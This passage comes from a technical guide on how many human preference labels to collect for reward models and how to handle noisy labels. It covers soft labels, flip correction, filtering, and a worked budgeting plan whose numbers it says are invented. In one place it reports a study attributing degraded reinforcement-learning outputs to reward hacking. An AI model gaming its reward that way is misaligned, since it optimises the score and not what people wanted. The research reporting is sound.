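New pairs are better in both columns, but three labels per pair do little harm if the features are good. The price of a new pair matters as well. When pairs greatly outnumber features, the best number of labels per pair is about

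√[(cost of a new pair / cost of a label) × (4 / variance of the missing part)]

If a language model writes the answers for a fraction of a cent, the result is below 1, so each pair should get one label. If experts write the answers at four times the cost of a label, the best number in this example is four labels per pair.

Experiments outside preference learning also favour spreading labels over more items. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026), which predicted how groups of annotators would label conversations, compared spreading a fixed budget over many items with concentrating it on a few. Spreading did better at all 15 budget settings, significantly so at 14. In *Training Dense Retrievers with Multiple Positive Passages* (2026), a search model trained on a fixed number of labels ranked results best when each query had one labelled passage, and worse as the labels covered fewer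 queries. The second result is only an analogy, since the extra labels for each query went to different passages rather than repeating a judgement.

Collecting repeated labels and then discarding the disputed pairs wastes more labels. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends three annotators per pair and removes pairs with less than 70% agreement. Two out of three is 67%, so only unanimous pairs remain. At a gap of 0.2, 300 labels on 100 pairs then leave about 26 pairs, and 35% of those have the wrong label. These 26 pairs provide about as much information about which answer people prefer as 220 single labels, so the filter wastes over a quarter of the 300 labels.

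Repeated labels can make training more efficient if the model uses them to estimate how strong a preference is. *ResponseRank* treats agreement between annotators as a sign of strength, and on one benchmark it matched the ordinary method with about 30% fewer pairs. Labelling every pair twice doubles the cost of labelling, which outweighs that saving, so the method is useful mainly when the repeated labels already exist.

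The choice of new pairs also matters. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) found it better to label pairs with small predicted gaps and to spend more of the budget in early rounds. Lin and colleagues found instead that reward models trained better on pairs with large gaps. The first study used an artificial judge, whereas Lin and colleagues used the human labels in HH-RLHF. They had GPT-4 judge 512 of those pairs again, and it agreed with the original label on 83% of the fifth with the largest predicted gaps but on less than half of the fifth with the smallest. In the linear model, a label on a pair with a gap of 2 gives 42% as much information as one on an even pair, if the answers' features differ by the same amount in both pairs. Close pairs are therefore worth labelling if the labels accurately record what people prefer, but not if the annotators are guessing.

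### Repeats in test sets

The case for repeated labels is stronger for test sets. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) simulated comparisons between two models that predict human ratings. They found that 5 to 10 ratings per item were often too few, and that as many as 100 could give more reliable results for the same budget. For training data, by contrast, they cite a 2014 finding by a different Lin and colleagues that single labels on more items are more valuable.

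The best number of labels per item depends on what the test measures. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) simulated tests that use categories instead of numerical ratings. About 1,000 total labels were enough for at least one measure in every dataset, usually with more than 10 labels per item. Korn and Welty (2026) summarize this work in *Building better AI benchmarks*. They advise using more items to test whether a model matches the majority, and more raters per item to test whether it captures the range of opinion.

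Unlike a reward model, which always gives the same score to the same text, the two models compared in these simulations also gave several varying responses to each item. For measuring overall accuracy on a reward-model test, adding pairs will usually help more than adding repeats, though repeats are still useful for telling close pairs from clear ones.

A pilot can show where a test's uncertainty comes from. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) divided the variance of a benchmark score into parts due to the choice of questions, the wording of the prompt and repeated runs. Questions accounted for 80%, so the plan was to add questions first and, once all 200 available questions were in use, to spend the remaining budget on new wordings. A plan that only added questions could not reduce its error beyond that point.

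### Many labels from the same people

All the calculations so far treat labels as independent, but most annotators label many pairs, and their tastes carry over from one to the next. The formula for effective votes on a panel of AI judges applies here, with one annotator's labels in place of the panel's votes. If 2,000 people each label 50 pairs, and the correlation between two labels from the same person is 0.05, the 100,000 labels are divided by 1 + 49 × 0.05, or 3.45, which leaves about 29,000 effective labels. With 10 labels per person, the same dataset would have about 69,000 effective labels but would require 10,000 people.

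More labels from the same annotators soon stop helping. If labels from the same annotator have a correlation of 0.05, 20 annotators can provide at most 20/0.05, or 400, effective labels, however many they give. A correlation of 0.05 arises when annotators' own reward gaps between two systems have a standard deviation of about 0.45. With 20 annotators, that variation keeps the standard error of the average gap above 0.10.

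In a reward model, the correlation differs between features. Annotators may disagree persistently about length but not about factual errors. The correction would then apply fully to the reward for length and hardly at all to the reward for accuracy. The correction also depends on whose preferences the developer wants to measure. If the developer is interested only in these 20 people, their lasting differences are not a source of error.

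Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, simulated how many ratings it takes to detect a difference between two models, using a test set of social media comments that annotators had rated in batches of 20. When the simulations treated the ratings on each comment as separate, 500 ratings were enough. When they kept each batch's raters together, it took 1,000 or 2,500, depending on the measure. The increase of two to five times is approximate because the study tried only a few numbers of ratings, with none between 1,000 and 2,500.

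Lee checked for correlation between votes on the same prompt and found almost none, as expected when prompts rarely repeat. That check does not cover correlation between votes from the same person. Lee also calculates the effect of a small correlation among all votes, as might happen if every annotator read the same slanted instructions. At a correlation of 0.001, the effective number of votes can never exceed 1,000. A comparison with a margin of 0.05 needs 1,051 effective votes, so collecting more votes would never be enough.

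### A worked plan

Suppose a developer wants a reward model for an assistant that answers patients' questions about medicines. The developer specifies adult patients as the population and wants the model to rank pairs of the assistant's own answers. All the results below are invented.

In the pilot, 1,000 randomly chosen pairs get four labels each, and the annotators agree 63% of the time, so the true gaps have a standard deviation of about 1.4. Another 20,000 pairs get one label each. The developer splits these into halves with different prompts and annotators, and trains a reward model on each. On new pairs, the difference between the two models' predicted gaps has a standard deviation of 0.9. As in the earlier example, this corresponds to about 1,000 features.

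Next, the developer decides that the smallest gap that matters is 0.5, a split of 62 to 38, and accepts 5% wrong signs at that gap. This requires a standard error of 0.30 and about 44,000 training pairs. Across all gaps, about 7% of signs would be wrong, mostly on pairs with gaps below 0.5.

Each pilot annotator labelled 20 pairs. Because the two halves had different annotators, the spread of 0.9 already includes the effect of clustering, and a separate correction would count it twice. The estimate of 44,000 labels holds only if each annotator still labels 20 pairs, which requires 2,200 annotators. If the correlation is 0.05 and the developer has each annotator label 50 pairs instead, the same precision requires about 77,000 labels from about 1,550 annotators.

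| Purpose | Labels |
|---|---|
| Four labels on each of 1,000 pairs | 4,000 |
| One label on each of 20,000 pairs for the first reward models | 20,000 |
| One label on each of 24,000 further training pairs | 24,000 |
| Six more labels on each of the first 1,000 pairs | 6,000 |
| Total | 54,000 |

At $2 to $5 per label, this would cost between $108,000 and $270,000. Half of the 24,000 further pairs should come after the assistant has had some training, because its answers will change. If the features of the new answers differ twice as much, the share of wrong signs at a gap of 0.5 rises from 5% to about 21%.

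The 1,000 pairs with ten labels stay out of training and serve as the test set, and none of their annotators should label training pairs. The developer sorts them into close and clear pairs by the first five votes, then uses the other five to test the model. Using the same votes for both would make the margins look too large. Agreement among the second five votes gives the typical margin m in each group, and the share of signs that the model gets right is roughly

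1/2 + (agreement between model and votes − 1/2) / (2m)

For pairs whose rewards differ by 0.5, a model that gets the sign of the difference wrong on 5% of them agrees with 61% of the votes, and one that gets it wrong on 20% agrees with 57%. Telling the two models apart takes about 2,000 votes, or 400 such pairs with five votes each.

The developer should fix the stopping rule before the main collection begins. In this plan, the developer trains and tests at 11,000, 22,000 and 44,000 pairs. Collection stops early only if the upper end of the 95% interval for the share of wrong signs at a gap of 0.5 is below 5% at two checks in a row. Stopping at the first good result would favour results that were good by chance. For the same reason, the developer keeps another 300 pairs, with ten labels each, for a single test after collection ends, which adds 3,000 labels.

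If the error rate is still too high at 44,000 pairs, the next step depends on the test errors and on the difference between models trained on separate halves of the data. If the difference is still shrinking in proportion to 1/√n and the test errors are falling with it, the developer can use both to calculate how many more pairs to collect. If the difference is shrinking but the test errors have stopped falling, the models share a mistake that more labels of the same kind won't correct. The developer should then spend the money on different annotators, clearer instructions or a better starting model.

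## Reducing wrong updates when the data are fixed

A developer who can't collect more labels can still change how the loss uses the existing ones, which ones are kept, and how strongly training acts on the resulting scores. Most of these remedies correct the size of reward gaps or updates but leave wrong signs in place. Filtering labels and skipping updates change how many wrong signs training acts on, but both also discard good data.

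### Votes as soft labels

Suppose five people judge a pair and three of them prefer answer A. With a majority label, the pair counts as a win for A, just like a unanimous pair. A soft label keeps the vote share, so A enters the loss as 0.6 instead of 1:

loss = −0.6 × log P(A preferred) − 0.4 × log P(B preferred)

This loss is lowest at a gap of log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. With the majority label, it would keep falling as the gap grew.

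The majority label and the soft label both favour A, so if B is really better, both have the wrong sign. Soft labels help when the reward model pools similar pairs. Suppose there are 100 similar pairs, each with a true gap of 0.2 and five votes. About 59% of the majorities favour the better answer, so the fitted gap is 0.38, almost twice the true one. The vote shares average 55%, which gives the correct gap of 0.2. Majority labels also discard the margin, counting a 3-to-2 vote as much as a 5-to-0 vote, so the pooled gap has the wrong sign about 3% of the time, compared with 1.3% for vote shares.

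Fang and colleagues compared soft and majority labels on four datasets with repeated judgements. Soft labels produced smaller gaps, but their effect on accuracy was mixed. On MultiPref, switching from soft to majority labels raised accuracy on RewardBench from 71.7% to 75.9% but lowered it on a second benchmark, PPE-P, from 59.3% to 57.1%. The switch also raised the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities on PPE-P from 0.236 to 0.295, which is worse than the 0.25 from predicting 50% every time.

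The two MultiPref reward models were about equally good at picking the best of several answers. But in reinforcement learning, the one trained on majority labels soon led to worse answers, which Fang and colleagues attribute to reward hacking.

Soft labels help only if the dataset contains several votes per pair, in which case they require no further annotation. Fang and colleagues consider the resulting smaller reward gaps a limitation because they hide how divisive a pair is, but these gaps are correct if the votes define the true gap.

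### Recorded strength of preference

Some datasets record how much better the annotator thought the chosen answer was. A simple way to use these ratings is to give each one a fixed soft label, such as 0.95 for the strongest preference and 0.65 for the weakest. The label for "slightly better" should be the share of judges who would choose the same answer, but developers often guess it.

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, instead learn the meaning of the ratings from the data. Their model places a series of cut-offs along the scale of reward gaps:

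P(rating above a cut-off) = 1 / (1 + exp(cut-off − gap))

A reward gap near zero makes a tie likely, a larger gap makes "slightly better" likely, and so on. Training adjusts the cut-offs between ratings together with the reward model. A "slightly better" rating therefore penalizes a gap that is too large as well as one with the wrong sign.

They compared this method with ordinary Bradley-Terry training, which ignores the ratings:

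| Errors on RewardBench | Bradley-Terry | Learned cut-offs |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs ranked wrongly | 433 | 282 |
| Average gap on those pairs | 3.83 | 0.50 |
| Largest gap on those pairs | About 20 | About 2.5 |

The 87% fall in the average wrong gap depends on the scale of the scores, unlike the 35% fall in wrong rankings. The method penalises large cut-offs, which also keeps the scores small. In a related run, the average scores settled between 0 and 2 for chosen answers and between −1 and −2 for rejected ones, so a gap of 20 would have been very unlikely whether or not the ranking was right. Dividing each model's average wrong gap by its average gap over all pairs would make the comparison fair. If training divides by each group's standard deviation, shrinking all the scores by the same factor does not change the updates.

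The comparison also used a language model and dataset on which the method did especially well. The method's main version had the highest average score on RewardBench in three of the six combinations of model and dataset. Fixed soft labels ranked first of six methods in one combination and last in two.

Afsharrad and colleagues then added noise to the ratings. Moving every rating up or down one level hardly changed RewardBench accuracy (84.3% before, 84.6% after), but replacing half the ratings with random ones lowered it to 75.7%. A one-level move can turn "slightly better" into "better" or a tie, but never into a preference for the other answer, so errors in recorded strength did far less harm than errors in direction.

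Training cut-offs together with the rewards works better than adding them to a finished reward model. Afsharrad and colleagues added cut-offs to reward models trained with three other methods, and the best of these came within one level of the annotator's rating on 48.7% of test pairs. The model trained with both together did so on 72.5%.

*ResponseRank* uses only the order of preference strengths. It sorts comparisons within a group from strongest to weakest, adds a fixed score of zero at the end, and trains the reward model to reproduce that order. Placing zero last trains the model to score each chosen answer higher than its rejected alternative. The developer can form a separate group for each annotator, so that one person's "clear" preference is never ranked against another's.

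On MultiPref, the method's success depended on how preference strength was measured. Measuring it by agreement among the four annotators raised accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench 2 by 3.0 percentage points. Using the annotators' own ratings of "slight" or "clear" raised it by 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant, and using response times did not help. Random strengths improved accuracy on MultiPref's own test pairs but not on RewardBench 2, so part of the gain on MultiPref came from less overfitting. The method discards ties, which are direct evidence of small reward differences.

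### Dropping or relabelling doubtful pairs

If most pairs have only one label, the developer can look for labels that contradict the rest of the data. To find them, *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) averages the predictions of ten reward models. In one pair, someone asked how to study for a test, and the label favoured the reply "That's a tough one" over a paragraph of study advice. On average, the models scored the chosen answer 5.86 lower than the rejected one.

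The developer can drop such a pair, reverse its label, or use the Bradley-Terry formula to turn the models' average gap into a soft label. The soft label for "That's a tough one" is 0.003 instead of the original 1, which is almost a reversal. A pair with an average gap near zero gets a soft label of about 0.5.

Wang and colleagues found that reward models trained only on the fifth of pairs with the lowest average gaps did worse than chance on test pairs, and those trained on the next fifth were about 50% accurate. Honest labels could produce the same result, because the filter selects votes against the majority, and a model trained only on those votes will learn the opposite of what most people prefer.

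In their earlier report on the experiments, the team reversed the labels on the lowest tenth of pairs, trained a language model with the resulting reward model, and had GPT-4 compare its answers with those of a model trained the ordinary way. The new model won 66% of comparisons on harmlessness and lost 10%. On helpfulness, it won 20% and lost 20%. Combining soft labels with a requirement for wider gaps on clear pairs did slightly better, with 69% wins and 7% losses on harmlessness, and 24% wins and 16% losses on helpfulness. None of these runs penalised the language model for moving away from its starting point, so flaws in the ordinary reward model may have done more damage than usual.

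Filtering exaggerates reward gaps even when the models are right about which answer is better. Suppose 1,000 similar pairs have a true gap of 1, so about 731 labels favour the better answer and 269 favour the worse one. If the filter drops 150 of the 269, the fitted gap rises to 1.8. If it reverses those 150 instead, the gap rises to 2.0.

Filtering can create a sign error when the filtering models are wrong. At a reward gap of 0.2, about 550 of 1,000 labels favour the better answer. If the models prefer the worse answer and the filter drops 150 of those 550 labels, 400 correct labels and 450 wrong ones remain. Training the filtering models on other prompts stops them from memorising the labels they check, but it does not remove biases found throughout the dataset.

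The filter can also remove a minority's preferences. In the earlier example, nurses prefer answer A by a gap of 0.5 and patients prefer B by the same gap. If nurses make up three-quarters of the pool, the models will learn that A is better. Dropping every label for B would remove 62% of the patients' labels but only 38% of the nurses'. Before using a filter, the developer should compare how many labels it removes from each group of annotators. The developer should not filter the test labels, because removing disputed pairs from the test set makes any reward model look more accurate.

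### Correcting for a known flip rate

If labels flip at random and the developer knows how often, a change to the loss can undo the average effect. El Mansouri and colleagues adapt a 2013 method by Natarajan and colleagues, which combines the losses for the recorded label and the opposite label so that their average equals the loss on clean labels. For a preference loss in which a share f of labels flip in either direction, the method gives:

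corrected loss = [(1 − f) × loss for recorded label − f × loss for opposite label] / (1 − 2f)

With 10% flips, the recorded label gets a weight of 1.125 and the opposite label a weight of −0.125. Suppose 75% of judges prefer A, so that after the flips 70% of the labels do. The correction recovers the original share, since 0.70 × 1.125 − 0.30 × 0.125 = 0.75. The result depends heavily on the assumed rate:

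| Assumed flip rate | Corrected share for A | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 0.85 |
| 10% (correct) | 75% | 1.10 |
| 20% | 83% | 1.61 |
| 30% | 100% | No finite value |

Correcting for flipped labels multiplies every preference margin by 1/(1 − 2f), where f is the assumed flip rate. This factor is positive for any f below 50%, so the correction never changes a margin's sign and can't fix a wrong sign caused by an unlucky sample of votes.

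The flip rate f should count only random flips, because the Bradley-Terry model already accounts for ordinary disagreement. If reward models disagree with 25% of the labels and a developer treats all of those labels as flips, the correction turns a real 75 to 25 split into a unanimous preference. Pairs with an obvious answer give a better estimate of f, because nearly all disagreement about them comes from mistakes.

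The negative weight can also cause trouble in a flexible reward model, which can lower the loss without limit by widening the gap on a single training pair. A safer method leaves the label alone and applies the flips to the prediction. If P is the predicted chance of the recorded choice, the loss becomes

−log[(1 − f) × P + f × (1 − P)]

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) used flip correction, assuming that people comparing video clips answer 10% of questions at random. This correction widens the reward gaps that a model learns, so it is suitable when careless labels have made them too small. Label smoothing, which replaces each label of 1 with a value such as 0.9, shrinks the gaps and is suitable when overfitting has made them too large.

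If labels flip more often in one direction, correcting for the flips can change the sign of an estimated reward difference. Suppose 45% of judges prefer the longer answer, but a fifth of the votes for the shorter one are recorded for the longer one. The longer answer then gets 56% of the labels. Subtracting 0.2 and dividing by 0.8 restores the 45%. An assumed flip rate that is too low may leave the sign wrong, and one that is too high may reverse a correct sign.

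In GRPO with right-or-wrong marks, the corresponding formula is

corrected reward = (mark − share of bad answers passed) / (1 − share of bad answers passed − share of good answers failed)

If the grader passes 10% of bad answers and fails 20% of good ones, the correction changes the reward for a pass from 1 to 1.29 and the reward for a fail from 0 to −0.14. In a group with two passes and two fails, the advantages change from ±0.5 to ±0.71 before they are divided by the group's standard deviation. This restores the average size of the updates, but any wrongly marked answer keeps its wrong sign and counts 1.43 times as much. If the developer wrongly assumes rates of 20% and 30%, all the advantages are 1.4 times as large as they should be. The signs reverse only if the assumed rates add up to more than 100%.

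El Mansouri and colleagues tested the correction in 22 comparisons with Dr. GRPO, and accuracy rose in all of them. With existing reward models as graders, the largest gain was from 52.5% to 59.2% on primary-school mathematics. On programming problems, one model's accuracy rose from 9.0% to 10.5% and another's from 8.6% to 8.7%.

These gains may not come from removing noise. El Mansouri and colleagues used the same error rates for every question in a run, so the correction multiplied all the Dr. GRPO advantages by one number. A developer could get the same effect by taking larger steps and weakening the penalty for moving away from the starting model. In one test with artificial flips, the corrected run reached 71.0%, while training on exact marks reached 65.7%. The team suggests that the correction also acts as regularisation, but the larger steps could explain the result too.

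In ordinary GRPO, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the correction, so El Mansouri and colleagues divide by an estimate of what the standard deviation would be without flips. This raised accuracy by 2 to 3 points in three comparisons. However, the correction should make no difference with the usual divisor, and one of their runs with it scored 3.7 points lower than its uncorrected counterpart, so chance could account for the gains.

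Estimating the error rates requires answers that the developer knows to be right or wrong. For mathematics, El Mansouri and colleagues used 747 right and 747 wrong answers. For one reward model, their formula guarantees, with 95% confidence, that the correction is within about 24% of the right size, while the usual standard error suggests about 10%. However, they made the wrong answers by changing numbers in correct ones, and a grader may catch these errors more easily than a language model's own mistakes.

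### Smaller updates for uncertain scores

A developer with several reward models can hold back training on answers that the models score differently. Banerjee and colleagues take the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model and, for each answer, multiply it by the variance of the reward models' scores. An overrated answer keeps its high score, but its probability rises less if the reward models disagree about it.

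In one experiment, 80 copies of the small language model GPT-2 were trained with this method and 80 with the ordinary one, using ten reward models. A larger reward model judged 29% of the copies trained with the ordinary method to be worse than the starting model, compared with 5% of those trained with this method. The average reward was about the same, at 0.34 compared with 0.31. In six other tests, where an AI judge gave each answer a range of scores, the share of copies that ended up worse fell by 5 to 29 percentage points.

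Part of the benefit may come from a stronger penalty overall. The ordinary method gave every answer a weight of 1, while the variances among the ten reward models were mostly between 3 and 14 on benchmark answers. Banerjee and colleagues also tested one judge with its scale narrowed from 100 points to 10. Results varied 4.5 times as much between ordinary runs as between runs with the new method on the wide scale, but only 1.8 times as much on the narrow scale. They attribute the smaller gap to the uncertainties becoming more alike, but the narrower scale also reduced the variances and so weakened the penalty. Comparing the method with a uniform penalty of the same average strength would separate the two explanations.

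Other methods subtract a penalty from the score itself, which can change the sign of an advantage. The penalty helps only if the reward models disagree more about bad answers than good ones. Bukharin and colleagues found a clear relationship between disagreement and answer quality only on answers written to provoke disagreement, so a penalty on ordinary answers may add noise to training, although they did not measure this directly.

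With a signal-to-noise ratio of 1, 25% of advantages have the wrong sign. A calculation suggests that this share would rise to 27% if the penalty were unrelated to quality and varied half as much as the scoring errors. It therefore makes sense to apply the penalty only when disagreement is well above its usual level.

Fang and colleagues found that penalties can also help. They trained a reward model to predict both the average reward and how much opinions vary, then used it to choose the best of several answers. Subtracting a multiple of the predicted spread from the average led to better choices. A penalty is especially useful in this setting because picking the highest score favours answers whose scores are too high.

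### Shrinking and skipping

Shrinking multiplies an estimated advantage by a number between zero and one, so it can't change the sign. Skipping sets the advantage to zero if the evidence is too weak. To compare them, suppose that true advantages and errors follow normal curves with the same spread. The best guess at a true advantage is then half the estimate. If an estimate is z of its own standard deviations from zero, the chance that its sign is wrong is Φ(−z). Averaging this over all the estimates beyond a cut-off gives

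share of wrong signs among advantages used = share of advantages used / 4

The table applies this to 1,000 advantages. In the last column, a true advantage counts as negative if it has the opposite sign from the estimate.

| Method | Advantages used | Wrong signs used | Average estimate ÷ average true advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use all | 1,000 | 250 | 2 |
| Halve all | 1,000 | 250 | 1 |
| Skip the smallest half | 500 | 63 | 2 |
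| Skip the smallest half, halve the rest | 500 | 63 | 1 |

Skipping half the advantages avoids 187 wrong signs but discards 313 right ones. This reduces learning only slightly because the skipped advantages are small. If each update is proportional to the estimated advantage, the other half still provides 93% of the expected improvement.

The cut-off should depend on the estimated advantage divided by its standard error. The spread between reward models' estimates is a poor guide on its own, because estimates of a large advantage can vary widely in size and still all have the same sign. A developer can also skip a whole group when its scores vary no more than they would from errors alone. This is particularly useful when GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, because a near-tied group would otherwise get full-sized updates.

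Skipping updates is less necessary when errors are independent, because they largely cancel out over many updates. Repeated errors are more dangerous, but skipping catches them only if the reward models disagree or predict a small advantage, and no cut-off will catch a bias that all the models share.

### Choosing a remedy

The checks below use labels that the developer set aside before training.

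| Problem | Remedy | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Majority labels hide split votes | Use vote shares as soft labels | Predicted vote shares match held-out votes |
| Gaps are too large, and annotators rated strength | Learn cut-offs for the ratings | Wrong gaps shrink relative to the average gap |
| Labels flip at a known rate | Correct the loss for flips | Predictions match carefully checked labels |
| Some labels contradict a clear pattern | Soften them, and drop only evident mistakes | Accuracy rises on unfiltered labels, and no group of annotators loses far more labels than others |
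| Near-tied groups get large updates | Skip them, or do not divide by the standard deviation | Fewer updates favour the answer that lost a clear held-out vote |
| Reward models disagree about unusual answers | Penalise unusually high disagreement | Results beat those of an equally strong uniform penalty, according to a separate judge |
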